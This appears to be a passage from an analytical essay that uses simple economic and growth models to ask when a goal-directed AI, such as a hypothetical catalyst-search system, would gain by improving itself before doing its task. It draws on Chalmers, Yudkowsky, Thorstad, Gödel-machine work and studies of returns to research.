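A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let A be the AI's intelligence and C its compute, and set both to 1 at the start. Suppose its monthly output is

Output = A^a × C^b

The exponents measure how much each input matters for this job. If a is 1, 5% more intelligence gives 5% more output, and if a is 2, the same increase gives about 10% more.

Suppose a month's effort can raise intelligence by 5% or compute by 20%, and b is 0.5. The month spent on compute multiplies output by 1.20^0.5, a gain of 9.5%. If a is 1, the month spent on intelligence gains only 5%, so compute wins. If a is 2, intelligence gains 10.25% and wins narrowly. The break-even point is

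a = b × ln(1.20) / ln(1.05) ≈ 1.87

The same AI, with the same ability to improve itself, should therefore choose differently for different jobs. We expect a to be high when one hard step blocks progress and a cleverer chemist might find a way around it. For routine screening, a should be low and b should be higher.

The value of a depends on which test we use to measure intelligence. A checker can avoid this problem by giving the AI and its improved successor the same set of old catalyst problems and comparing how many each solves in a week. The checker can then repeat the test with the original AI running on 20% more compute.

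The better investment can also change from one month to the next. Suppose the first month's effort raises compute by 20% but uses up most of the company's budget, so a second month would add only 8%. That would raise output by 3.9%, less than the 5% available from improving intelligence, even when a is 1. The AI should therefore get compute first and then work on itself. Returns to self-improvement may shrink as well. According to *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, an AI can improve at many levels, from its hardware to its master algorithm, with diminishing returns at each level but gains that might multiply across levels. An AI with that many options would probably switch among them as the returns to each fell.

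### If intelligence speeds up everything else

Defenders of the priority claim can reasonably reply that the model treats intelligence as one input among others, while intelligence also helps an AI get the other inputs. A more intelligent AI could make a better case for a larger budget, write better tools and know which records to read. Improving its own intelligence first might therefore be the right choice even when the direct gain is smaller than from the alternatives.

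To test this reply in the model, we keep a at 1 and b at 0.5 and assume that the AI acquires compute faster in proportion to its intelligence. After one month of self-improvement, a month spent acquiring compute increases compute by 21% instead of 20%. The middle column below shows the increase in output after two months under each plan.

| Two-month plan | Intelligence speeds up getting compute | Each speeds up getting the other |
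|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, then compute | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Compute, then intelligence | 15.0% | 16.1% |
| Compute in both months | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Intelligence in both months | 10.3% | 10.3% |

In the middle column, the reply is right that an AI that is going to work on both intelligence and compute should start with intelligence. But the AI would do better to spend both months on compute, so the reply doesn't show that it should work on its intelligence at all.

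The reply is stronger when the AI has more time to prepare. Spending the first month on intelligence and the rest on compute overtakes spending every month on compute only after twelve months, when output reaches 3.00 times its starting level instead of 2.99. The catalyst AI has ten months in total, so it would never reach that point, even if it did no chemistry. But if the effect were stronger, and 5% more intelligence raised the monthly gain in compute from 20% to 25%, improving intelligence first would produce more output within four months.

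Extra compute could also speed up self-improvement. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky identifies the key issue for an intelligence explosion as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", in which an AI invests more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms to get more cognitive labor, which then produces larger, faster or better-designed minds. In the right-hand column of the table, each input speeds up work on the other, so a month of self-improvement brings 6% instead of 5% if it follows a month spent on compute. In that case, compute should come first even if the AI does both. Compute and money also help an AI get everything else, so the fact that intelligence does this doesn't by itself show that it has priority.

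The reply is most convincing when the AI can't obtain the other means at its present level of intelligence. For instance, it may not know how to build a useful simulator until it understands the chemistry better. The reply is weakest when the AI is waiting for something that thinking can't speed up, such as a shipment of chips or a manager's signature.

### Goals that leave little to gain

Some goals give an AI almost no reason to improve itself. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It doesn't need to enhance its own cognition, and doing so would be irrational because it would delay the milk. Sharadin gives the example of buying a stick of gum right now at the corner store, which he is just as likely to manage with one dollar as with a million.

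A defender could answer with an example from Bostrom. Even an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources, because after making them it could count them repeatedly to be sure there are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and the checks used up nothing it cared about. More intelligence might be useful in the same way, by making the agent slightly surer of success. But time matters to someone who wants gum right now. Also, the agent in Bostrom's example makes the paperclips first and looks for extra certainty afterward, which is the opposite of the order the priority claim predicts.

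Whether the catalyst AI improves itself first could depend heavily on how its goal is worded. Suppose the company wants any catalyst that costs 10% less, and the AI expects to find one in about three months at its present level. It has seven months to spare, so self-improvement would only be insurance. If the company instead wants the cheapest catalyst possible, more ability would be useful right up to the deadline.

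Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that an AI that settles for "good enough" can still face pressure to improve without limit. A satisficer is content once its expected utility, the average value it places on an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, reaches a set level. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it can never expect to do worse than a satisficer that values the same things. If a satisficer finds planning hard and rewriting itself easy, its simplest way to reach its target may be to turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer do the planning.

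A commenter on the post gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips who is about to go on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she can expect (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She therefore has a reason to rewrite herself as a maximizer before the toss.

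Other commenters objected that Sally shouldn't value a tenth paperclip if nine are enough. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to her, she can expect 8.5 either way and has no reason to change. Armstrong answers that such an agent is already a maximizer with a cap on what it values, and he thinks the remaining disagreement is about words. But the cap matters for the priority claim, because an agent that gains nothing above nine paperclips has less use for greater ability.

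Armstrong's argument supports the priority claim only indirectly. Sally changes how she chooses, but she doesn't become more intelligent. Once she is a maximizer, she may have more reason to improve herself, subject to all the comparisons above. Before that, if several actions would meet her target, her rule doesn't determine which one she takes. A satisficer that could reach its target by doing the chemistry might do that without changing itself first.

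### Goals chosen at random

None of these examples settles how common such goals are, and Bostrom's thesis is only about a wide range of goals. Gallow therefore asks what we should expect from Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He gives every way the world could turn out a random score for how much Sia would like it. The scores have the same average, are as likely to be above it as below it by any given amount, and are independent of one another. Sia then rates each action by its expected utility:

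EU(X) = Σ D(W) × P_X(W)

Here D(W) is her score for outcome W, and P_X(W) is how likely she thinks that outcome is if she does X.

Gallow proves that Sia, whose desires are random, is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, including improving herself and starting the job. With three or more actions, and outcome scores that follow a bell curve, she is somewhat more likely to choose an action whose results are predictable. Averaging over many possible outcomes pulls an action's rating toward the middle. For example, the rating of an action with four equally likely outcomes has half the spread of the rating of an action with one certain outcome, so it is less often the best or worst. Sia can't easily foresee what she would choose after enhancing her mind, so Gallow thinks this effect, if anything, makes her less likely to do it.

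Gallow does find a bias that a defender could try to use. In a series of decisions, Sia tends to prefer actions that leave her more choices later, and greater intelligence might open up new ones. But the effect depends on the details of the decision. In one of Gallow's cases, it makes her favor repeated games of Russian roulette over a safe option, because the safe option ends the series. For the catalyst AI, two months of self-improvement might open up new kinds of experiment, but the AI could have spent those months choosing what to test.

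The model's most questionable assumption is that the scores are independent. If they are, learning that Sia loves a world with ten paperclips gives us no more reason to expect her to like one with eleven. Most goals that people discuss have more of a pattern, which is a large part of why greater ability is so widely useful. Gallow's result is a strong objection to anyone who claims to know nothing about an AI's goals and still predicts that it will improve itself. It applies much less to an AI that a company trained for a particular job. Gallow accepts that it is fair to think such training makes a desire to do the job more likely than other desires, though he sets this aside in his argument. For the catalyst AI, a checker can start with the job and estimate how much more a better chemist would achieve than the one the company already has.

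## Calculating how long to improve before acting

The catalyst AI would get more done each month if it first became a better chemist, but it would test no catalysts while it was improving. Simple arithmetic shows when the gain outweighs the delay. In a simplified case, the AI starts with an ability of 1 and does one unit of work a month at that ability, two units a month at ability 2, and so on. It can't improve itself and work at the same time, and only work done before the deadline counts.

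### A single upgrade

Suppose an upgrade takes three months and doubles the AI's output. If T is the horizon, the number of months the AI has left, then starting work at once gives T units and upgrading first gives 2(T − 3). Upgrading is better if

2(T − 3) > T, which means T > 6.

With ten months, the AI gets 14 units instead of 10. With five months, it gets 4 instead of 5.

More generally, an upgrade that takes u months and multiplies output by m increases total output only if the AI's horizon, T, is longer than um/(m − 1) months. If three months of effort raised output by 20%, the AI would need a horizon of more than 18 months.

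The length of a round therefore matters as much as the size of the gain. If the catalyst AI's only option were an eight-month pretraining run, the new model would have to be more than five times as productive to make up for the lost time. An hour spent rewriting the scaffold would be worthwhile if it raised output by more than about 0.014%. Almost any competent agent should make a few quick improvements like this early on.

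### Improving for as long as it pays

Now suppose the AI improves gradually and can stop at any time. The improvement rate, k, is the fraction by which its ability rises in the first month if it spends that whole month improving. Take k = 0.5 and T = 10.

If gains don't compound, each month of improvement adds the same 0.5 to ability. After s months the AI has an ability of 1 + ks and T − s months left for chemistry, so

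Output = (1 + ks)(T − s)

The best s is 4 months. The AI then works for six months at ability 3 and produces 18 units, compared with 10 if it had never improved. After four months, improvement adds ability at a rate of 0.5 a month, which is worth 3 units over the six months left. The AI also loses work at a rate of 3 units a month while it improves, so it gains nothing by continuing.

If gains do compound, a more able AI improves itself proportionately faster. Ability grows exponentially, and

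Output = e^(ks) × (T − s)

where e is about 2.718. The best s is T − 1/k, or 8 months. The AI reaches an ability of about 55, works for only two months, and produces about 109 units.

These plans differ greatly, but the condition for starting to improve is the same in both. At the beginning, improvement adds ability at a rate of k a month, and the AI can use that ability for nearly all of its T months. The benefit is therefore kT units for every unit of work lost, and improving first pays only if

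kT > 1

Compounding affects how long the AI should keep improving itself, but not whether it should start. The claim that it would improve itself first therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Even if its gains never compound and it ends up only three times as capable as it began, an AI can have good reason to spend its first four months improving itself.

The table shows the best plans for a ten-month horizon at several improvement rates.

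| k | Months improving, no compounding | Output | Months improving, compounding | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.12 | 0.8 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 11.3 | 5.0 | 13.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 109.2 |

Just above the threshold, improving first makes little difference. At k = 0.12 with compounding, the AI spends 1.7 months improving itself and gains about 2%, so a small error in its estimate of k could make improving first a mistake.

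The first row uses the 5% a month from the earlier comparison between intelligence and compute. If output is proportional to ability, kT over ten months is only 0.5. A month spent on compute raised output by 9.5%, which makes kT 0.95, still below 1. Compute was the better of the two, but an AI with those options and ten months left should do neither and start on the chemistry.

T is the time remaining, so the answer changes as the deadline approaches. With k = 0.5, an AI that has nine months left should improve itself, and one that has a month left should not, even if it has made no improvements so far. *On Risk and Time Pressure* (2021) describes a similar switch in an economic model of an agent that can either think about a problem or try to solve it. Without a deadline, thinking is the safe option. When time is short, the agent may no longer be able to turn its thinking into a solution,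 so it tries to solve the problem even if it is unlikely to succeed.

If the AI overestimates k, it can spend too long improving and get less done. Suppose it expects a compounding rate of 0.5, plans eight months of improvement, and actually improves at 0.2. It ends up with 9.9 units, slightly fewer than if it had never improved, while the best plan for its true rate would have given 13.6. It could correct the plan after a month or two if it could measure its progress, but progress may be difficult to measure. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between a coding agent's score on programming tests and its potential for further self-improvement. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a high k.

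### When ability adds little to output

So far, doubling ability has doubled output. If output rises only as ability to the power a, the condition becomes

akT > 1

Suppose the laboratory's furnaces limit the speed of the search and a is 0.1. With k = 0.5 and T = 10, akT is 0.5, so improving first no longer increases total output. If the AI still spent eight months improving itself, it would become 55 times as able, but its output per month would rise by only about half. It would finish with 3 units instead of the 10 it would have produced by starting the search immediately.

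For this AI, the break-even value of a is 0.2. To check the priority claim, someone needs to know both how fast the AI improves and how much the job benefits from greater ability.

### Studying before earning

Economists have studied the same problem in people. Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, asked how a person should divide a lifetime between earning money and acquiring skills that raise later earnings. People do most of this learning while young, partly because they have more years left to benefit from it.

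In one version of his model, skill grows exponentially during full-time study, as in the compounding case above. The best plan is to study full-time and then switch to full-time work. People who learn faster should start earning later, and they earn more once they do. The table shows the same pattern. With compounding, the AI that improves at 0.2 a month starts work after five months, while the one that improves at 0.5 starts after eight. The faster AI spends most of the project improving itself, which an observer might mistake for neglecting its job.

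Ben-Porath didn't think real careers looked like this, since people keep learning after they start to earn. To explain the overlap, he assumed that extra effort within any one period brings smaller and smaller gains, so it makes sense to do some learning and some earning in the same period.

For example, let effort be the AI's ability multiplied by the share of its time spent on improvement, and suppose ability rises each month by 0.5 times the square root of effort. Four times the effort then brings only twice the gain. With ten months, the AI should spend the first three entirely on improvement, then start mixing in chemistry. Improvement should take about a third of its time by the end of month five and about a tenth by the end of month seven. This plan produces 28.6 units, compared with 25.4 for the best plan that switches only once, from improvement to chemistry.

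Diminishing returns of this kind also remove the kT threshold, because the first bit of effort is always very productive. If we replace 0.5 with 0.05 in the example, the AI should still work on improving itself, but it should start the chemistry at the same time and initially spend only about 6% of its time on improvement.

Some activities count as both improving and acting. Ben-Porath notes that people often learn while doing their jobs, and that it is then meaningless to divide their hours between work and learning. The catalyst AI could be in the same position if it learned something about chemistry from each failed test that it could use in later searches. Nobody could then say whether it improved itself or acted first.

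### Waiting for faster computers

The calculations above assume that the AI wants as much output as possible by a deadline, but it might instead want to finish a fixed job as soon as it can. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out this case for researchers with a long calculation to run and enough money for one computer. It assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, so waiting to buy delays the start of the calculation but gets the researchers a faster machine.

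If the job would take N months on today's computer, and speed grows at a rate of k a month, then waiting s months gives

Finishing time = s + N × e^(−ks)

Waiting helps only if kN is greater than 1, which is the earlier condition with the length of the job in place of the horizon. If computers double in speed every 18 months, waiting helps only for jobs longer than 26 months. A job that would take 41.2 months if started at once should start after a year's wait. It then takes 26 months on the new machine and finishes about three months earlier.

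In the version of the catalyst job where any catalyst that costs 10% less will do, the AI expects to find one in three months. With compounding gains and k = 0.5, kN is 1.5, so improving first helps. But the best plan is to improve for 0.8 months and then work on the job for two months, which saves less than a week.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applies the deadline version to AI developers, who must decide when to buy chips and start training. The best length for a training run is 1/g years, where g is the yearly rate at which the available technology improves. Counting only better hardware, the paper estimates g at 0.281, which gives a run of about 3.6 years. Adding progress in algorithms shortens the run to 1.2 years. Epoch AI, the research group that published the paper, later updated this figure to 8.6 months, mainly because it now estimates that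 algorithms improve about threefold a year.

The 2022 analysis also considers developers who can add new chips during a run. They don't need to delay training until they have a larger budget, because they can start now and buy more chips as money comes in. The catalyst AI might have a similar option. If its developer is training a better model on other computers, the AI can work on catalysts until the new model is ready and then hand over its results. The kT rule doesn't apply here, because the AI loses no working time while the developer makes the improvement.

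Renting chips also weakens the rule. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer who rents can wait until close to the deadline and then train briefly on many more chips. Similarly, an AI that could run thousands of copies in the final week would have reason to spend longer improving itself. But this only helps with tasks that the copies can do in parallel. If every catalyst needs a month in a test reactor, the AI has to choose its candidates at least a month before the deadline, however many copies it runs.

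### If there is no deadline

An AI without a deadline may still prefer earlier results to later ones. If it discounts future work at 5% a month, a unit of work loses 5% of its value with each month of delay. A constant 5% monthly risk that the company cancels the project would have the same effect on the AI's plan.

If there is also a deadline, the discount may hardly matter. In the compounding case, with ten months and k = 0.5, a 5% discount moves the best stopping time from 8.0 months to 7.9. The deadline already limits how long the AI can use its gains, and the discount barely changes their value over so short a period.

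With an endless horizon, the two growth cases give very different results. The AI whose gains don't compound adds 0.5 to its ability every month, so its percentage gain shrinks each time. After 18 months it reaches ability 10 and is improving by 5% a month. This only just offsets the discount, so it stops improving and starts work.

The compounding AI never reaches such a point, because its ability always grows by 50% a month, while the loss from delay is only 5% a month. A later starting date is always better, so it keeps improving and never begins the job, which means it produces nothing and does worse than if it had started on any date.

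With unlimited time and a growth rate that never falls, the model has no best plan, because starting work later would improve any plan that includes some work. This absurd result is a reason to doubt the assumption of permanent exponential growth, and I wouldn't read it as a prediction that a very capable AI would put off its job forever. If ability could not rise above 100, for example, the same AI would improve for about nine months and then start work.

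There are other reasons to doubt the assumption of steady exponential growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues describe such growth as a knife-edge case, in which slightly weaker feedback would slow growth and slightly stronger feedback would accelerate it. Physical limits can also end exponential growth. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) discusses an earlier calculation of when to launch a starship if spacecraft keep getting faster. Their speed can't keep growing exponentially, because it can't exceed the speed of light.

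*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) discusses a related problem, the "procrastination paradox". An agent puts off a task because it trusts its future self to do it, and the future self then puts it off for the same reason. Each delay seems justified, but the task never gets done. An AI that planned to improve first and work later would need some way to make sure it eventually started the work, such as the catalyst AI's deadline.

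### A machine that needs proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical machine that compares changing itself now with carrying on. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes how the machine starts with two programs, one that does its job and one that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function, which measures how well it is achieving its goal. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

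The search program looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than keeping the present code and continuing to search. The machine makes the change only if it finds such a proof. The new code can replace any part of the old software, including the search program.

The machine compares switching now with continuing to search, including any better rewrite it might find later. It therefore won't accept a small improvement now if waiting for a larger one would be better. Schmidhuber proves that any switch that passes this test is optimal in this sense, provided that the axioms are consistent. The utility function can also count the time spent searching and rewriting.

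One of his examples is a machine with a known lifespan of 100 years. It might find a proof that spending ten years building faster hardware would increase its total reward. By the rule for a single upgrade, this is true if the new hardware raises its yearly reward by more than about 11%, because the machine has 90 years left to use it.

In another example, the fridge is empty at eight in the evening and the shops close in half an hour. The machine doesn't have time to work out the best route, so it should make a quick change to its plans and go. Schmidhuber also describes an environment in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. In that case it might delete most of its software, including the search program, and become less intelligent. Machines of the same design can therefore prepare for a long time, act immediately or simplify themselves,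 depending on the goal and the time available.

The Gödel machine would be a poor model of a real AI deciding what to do, because it must ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. Some true statements can't be proven from its axioms, and others have proofs that would take too long to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) states that most changes to an AI can't in practice be proven beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent with some projects and confuse it with others.

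Their own system replaces proofs with experiments. A coding agent rewrites its scaffold, and the system tests each new version on programming problems. This makes self-improvement practical, but the tests only measure how good a new version is, not whether the time would have been better spent working on the task itself. In the experiments, people decided in advance to run the process for 80 rounds.

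Testing also takes time, and noisy results can make a useless change look good. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose a method that limits the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. They acknowledge a trade-off between accepting bad changes, missing good ones and doing more checks. If tests took up half of the catalyst AI's improvement time and cut k from 0.5 to 0.25, its best output with compounding would fall from 109 units to about 18.

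*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested four Anthropic and OpenAI models on a related choice, when to build reusable tools. Each model faced a series of 60 tasks of eight kinds and could build at most three tools, each for a single kind of task. Three kinds came up often and the others rarely, but the model didn't know in advance which kinds were common. A good strategy was to wait until a kind of task had appeared more than once before building a tool for it.

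When the problem was a game about colored balls, the models mostly waited. Only 4% to 28% of their choices to keep a color came the first time they saw it. When they had to write working scripts for mathematical problems, 88% to 100% of their choices to build came at first sight, although the best strategy was the same. The experiment limited the number of tools, not the time, so it doesn't measure how the models would handle a deadline. But it suggests that an AI can understand an investment problem in the abstract and still build too early in practice. If the catalyst AI spent its first week writing tools for itself, it could be doing so from a habit learned in training rather than from comparing the gain with the delay.

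## Checking whether gains continue

The kT rule uses the catalyst AI's initial rate of improvement and the time it has left to determine whether it should start improving itself. How long it should continue also depends on how much the later rounds add.

Suppose one round of improvement takes half a month and raises the AI's output by 10%. By the rule for a single upgrade, such a round increases the total work done if more than 5.5 months remain. If every round adds 10%, the AI should run nine rounds, which take four and a half months, and it finishes with about 13.0 units of work instead of 10. If each round instead adds half as much as the one before, the second round adds 5% and would increase the total only if more than 10.5 months remained. The AI has 9.5 months left at that point, so it should stop after one round and start on the chemistry, which gives it about 10.5 units.

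The AI improves itself first in both cases, but self-improvement takes up nearly half of the project in one and a twentieth in the other. Someone who knows only that the first round of improvement is worthwhile can't tell which case to expect.

### The amplification premise

The best-known argument that gains continue is the one Chalmers gives for his amplification premise, which takes us from AI+ to AI++. He calls the difference in intelligence between AI₁, the first AI+, and its creator δ (delta). One system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if the difference between them is at least δ. The argument then runs as follows:

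1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Absent defeaters, each AI in the series will create another that is significantly more intelligent than itself.
3. If the series never ends, it will eventually reach AI++.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, if there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 3 could fail if AI++ were so far away that no number of steps of size δ would reach it. Chalmers rules this out by treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

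That leaves step 2, which depends on the proportionality thesis. If AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the thesis implies that it can design a system at least 10% more intelligent than the best they could design. The same holds for the next system, and the next. After n generations intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ, so a hundredfold increase takes

ln(100) / ln(1.1) ≈ 48.3

which means 49 generations.

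Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% increase might lead to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is then

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Most of this gain comes early, since the first three rounds already raise the AI's intelligence to 1.18 times its starting level. However many more rounds it runs, its total gain will stay below 22%.

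McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can reach a limit. In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers points out that his definitions rule out such a series, because every step must be at least δ. This answers the logical objection, but it doesn't show that systems able to take such steps will exist. Chalmers agrees that the proportionality thesis is the key issue, says he has no knockdown argument for it, and regrets that none of the 26 contributions concentrated on it.

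He expects a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, making the next increase well above 10%. He adds that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet it seems to explain why Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing important.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds. He also points out that the argument shifts from intelligence to the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries, he argues, were more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing such systems. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis with little direct support, though they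 don't show that it is false.

### Replacing intelligence with a capacity G

Chalmers has another version of the argument that avoids the second criticism, because it doesn't mention intelligence. Let G be any ability that we can compare between systems, such as skill at programming. G(x) is how much of it system x has, and G′(x) is the highest level of G that x could give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying if we can create systems with more of it than we have, and if, for any two systems a and b in the resulting series with G(a) greater than G(b),

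G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

This means that a system with twice as much G can create systems with at least twice as much G. If AI₁ has δ times as much G as its creator, it can create an AI₂ with at least δ times as much as AI₁, and so on. A hundredfold increase takes at most log_δ(100) generations, rounded up, which is seven if G doubles each time.

We may not care about G itself, so Chalmers adds a second capacity, H, that we do care about. He requires only that a large enough increase in G will bring H to any level we choose. If a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, and G grows by 10% per generation, then reaching that level of H takes 73 generations instead of 49.

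For the catalyst AI, G might be programming and H chemistry. The AI could then fully satisfy the proportionality thesis and still gain little for its job. Chalmers warns that many of the abilities we care about don't amplify themselves, and will grow explosively only to the extent that they correlate with abilities that do. If the AI writes much better code after three rounds but solves no more of the old catalyst problems, further rounds of the same kind would do little to improve its work on catalysts.

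Chalmers notes that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. The catalyst AI needs even less, because it only has to know whether the thesis holds for the few rounds that fit into ten months.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats continued gains as a question about returns on investment, and introduces it with the example of a nuclear reactor. A neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in this way. (Yudkowsky calls it k, but it is unrelated to the improvement rate.) The reaction dies out if the factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

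In the first man-made reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each round of fission produced 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the one before, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released after a delay, and without them the factor was below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much it adds.

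Yudkowsky describes three positions on AI that correspond to different values of the factor. A factor below 1 means an "intelligence fizzle". On this view, most interesting problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts work w into improving itself gets back only about log(w). With 1,000 units of work, the return is 6.908. If the AI reinvests that, the return rises to 6.915 and stays there after another round.

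If the factor is slightly above 1, AI research grows like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades as people reinvest what they produce. A single AI contributes only a tiny part of the total, and growth speeds up gradually as AIs take over more of the work.

A value far above 1 means an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's evidence for this comes from human evolution. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains apparently didn't become exponentially harder. Humans also could never use the profits from agriculture or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could reinvest in its own hardware and algorithms. Yudkowsky admits this version of the evolutionary argument is very oversimplified. It is decent evidence against progress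 fizzling out just below human level, but much weaker evidence about engineers working above that level, where natural selection has never operated.

He sets aside the AI's preferences and asks how fast an AI could improve if it tried its hardest, reasoning that there is no point in slowing an AI down if its fastest possible rise is slow anyway. This is a sensible way to study growth, but even a very high multiplication factor would show only what an AI could do. He also observes that a roughly rational agent invests where it expects the highest returns, which may not be in itself.

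### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad argues against the strong hypothesis that AI intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average human. He says this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so most versions of the hypothesis assume growth faster than exponential. He compares this with a 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The population is now expected to level off at around 11 billion.

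One reply is that accelerating growth is less extraordinary than Thorstad suggests, because it has happened before. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that growth in world output has sped up significantly over the last 10,000 years. It also reports that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150 years, so acceleration can stop.

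His next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues accept in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) that returns to research diminish, but argue that automating research offsets this, and that progress in one field also makes research in others more productive. Whether the offset is large enough depends on the quantities in the growth equation below.

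Thorstad's third concern is bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can be made as fast as we like and the remaining tenth can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Suppose the catalyst AI needs nine days to design a change to itself and one day to test it. However quickly it learns to design, it will never finish more than one round a day. Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but his arithmetic shows only that a bottleneck limits how fast progress can go, not that progress must stop. Forethought points out that even a tenfold speed-up, with no acceleration after it, would fit a decade of AI progress into each year.

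He also expects resources and the laws of physics to limit improvement. The transistors in the best chips are about ten times as wide as an atom, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and a circuit overheats if too much energy goes through it. But if human intelligence is far below these limits, as Chalmers expects, they may rule out endless growth and still allow a hundredfold increase, or the two or three rounds of improvement that matter to an AI with a deadline.

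Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad thinks few readers will believe. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, which found that computing power increased exponentially but performance improved only linearly. He invites defenders of the hypothesis to produce other measures that have grown exponentially.

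The evaluation group METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI systems start to fail at it. Forethought describes the growth of this time horizon in recent years as exponential or perhaps faster. Yudkowsky notes that chess algorithms have recently improved much faster than the hardware, so returns on computing power are not the only returns that matter. But whether growth looks linear or exponential depends heavily on the scale used to measure it, and Thorstad's own chess example is exponential on some scales.

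*Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, responds to critics of the hypothesis by separating a weak version from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, is supported by much better arguments, and is less vulnerable to the objections. It also defends strong growth assumptions, using evidence from machine learning.

The priority claim rests on a weaker assumption than either version. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and an advance that small might be worth four months to the catalyst AI.

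### The growth equation

Recent work on these questions often uses a single equation for the speed at which ability grows:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, k is the improvement rate, and r is the returns exponent. If we set A to 1 at the start, growth begins at a rate of k whatever the value of r, and r determines what happens next. At r = 0 the AI gains the same amount of ability each month, and below 0 it gains less and less. At r = 0.5 its ability grows with the square of time. At r = 1 its ability grows exponentially, by the same percentage each month.

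When r is above 1, the percentage gain keeps rising, and the curve goes to infinity after 1/(k(r − 1)) months, which is five months if k = 0.2 and r = 2. Forethought doubts that anybody working on these models believes this will literally happen. Something outside the model must slow growth before the curve reaches infinity.

To explain where r comes from, economists start from a 1995 theory of Charles Jones:

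dA/dt = P × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and P is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling it makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers get in one another's way or discover the same things. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above 0 makes the percentage growth rate fall over time, as Thorstad expects.

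The picture changes when the technology supplies its own researchers. Let A be the efficiency with which AI uses compute, and suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives a total exponent of

r = 1 + λ − β

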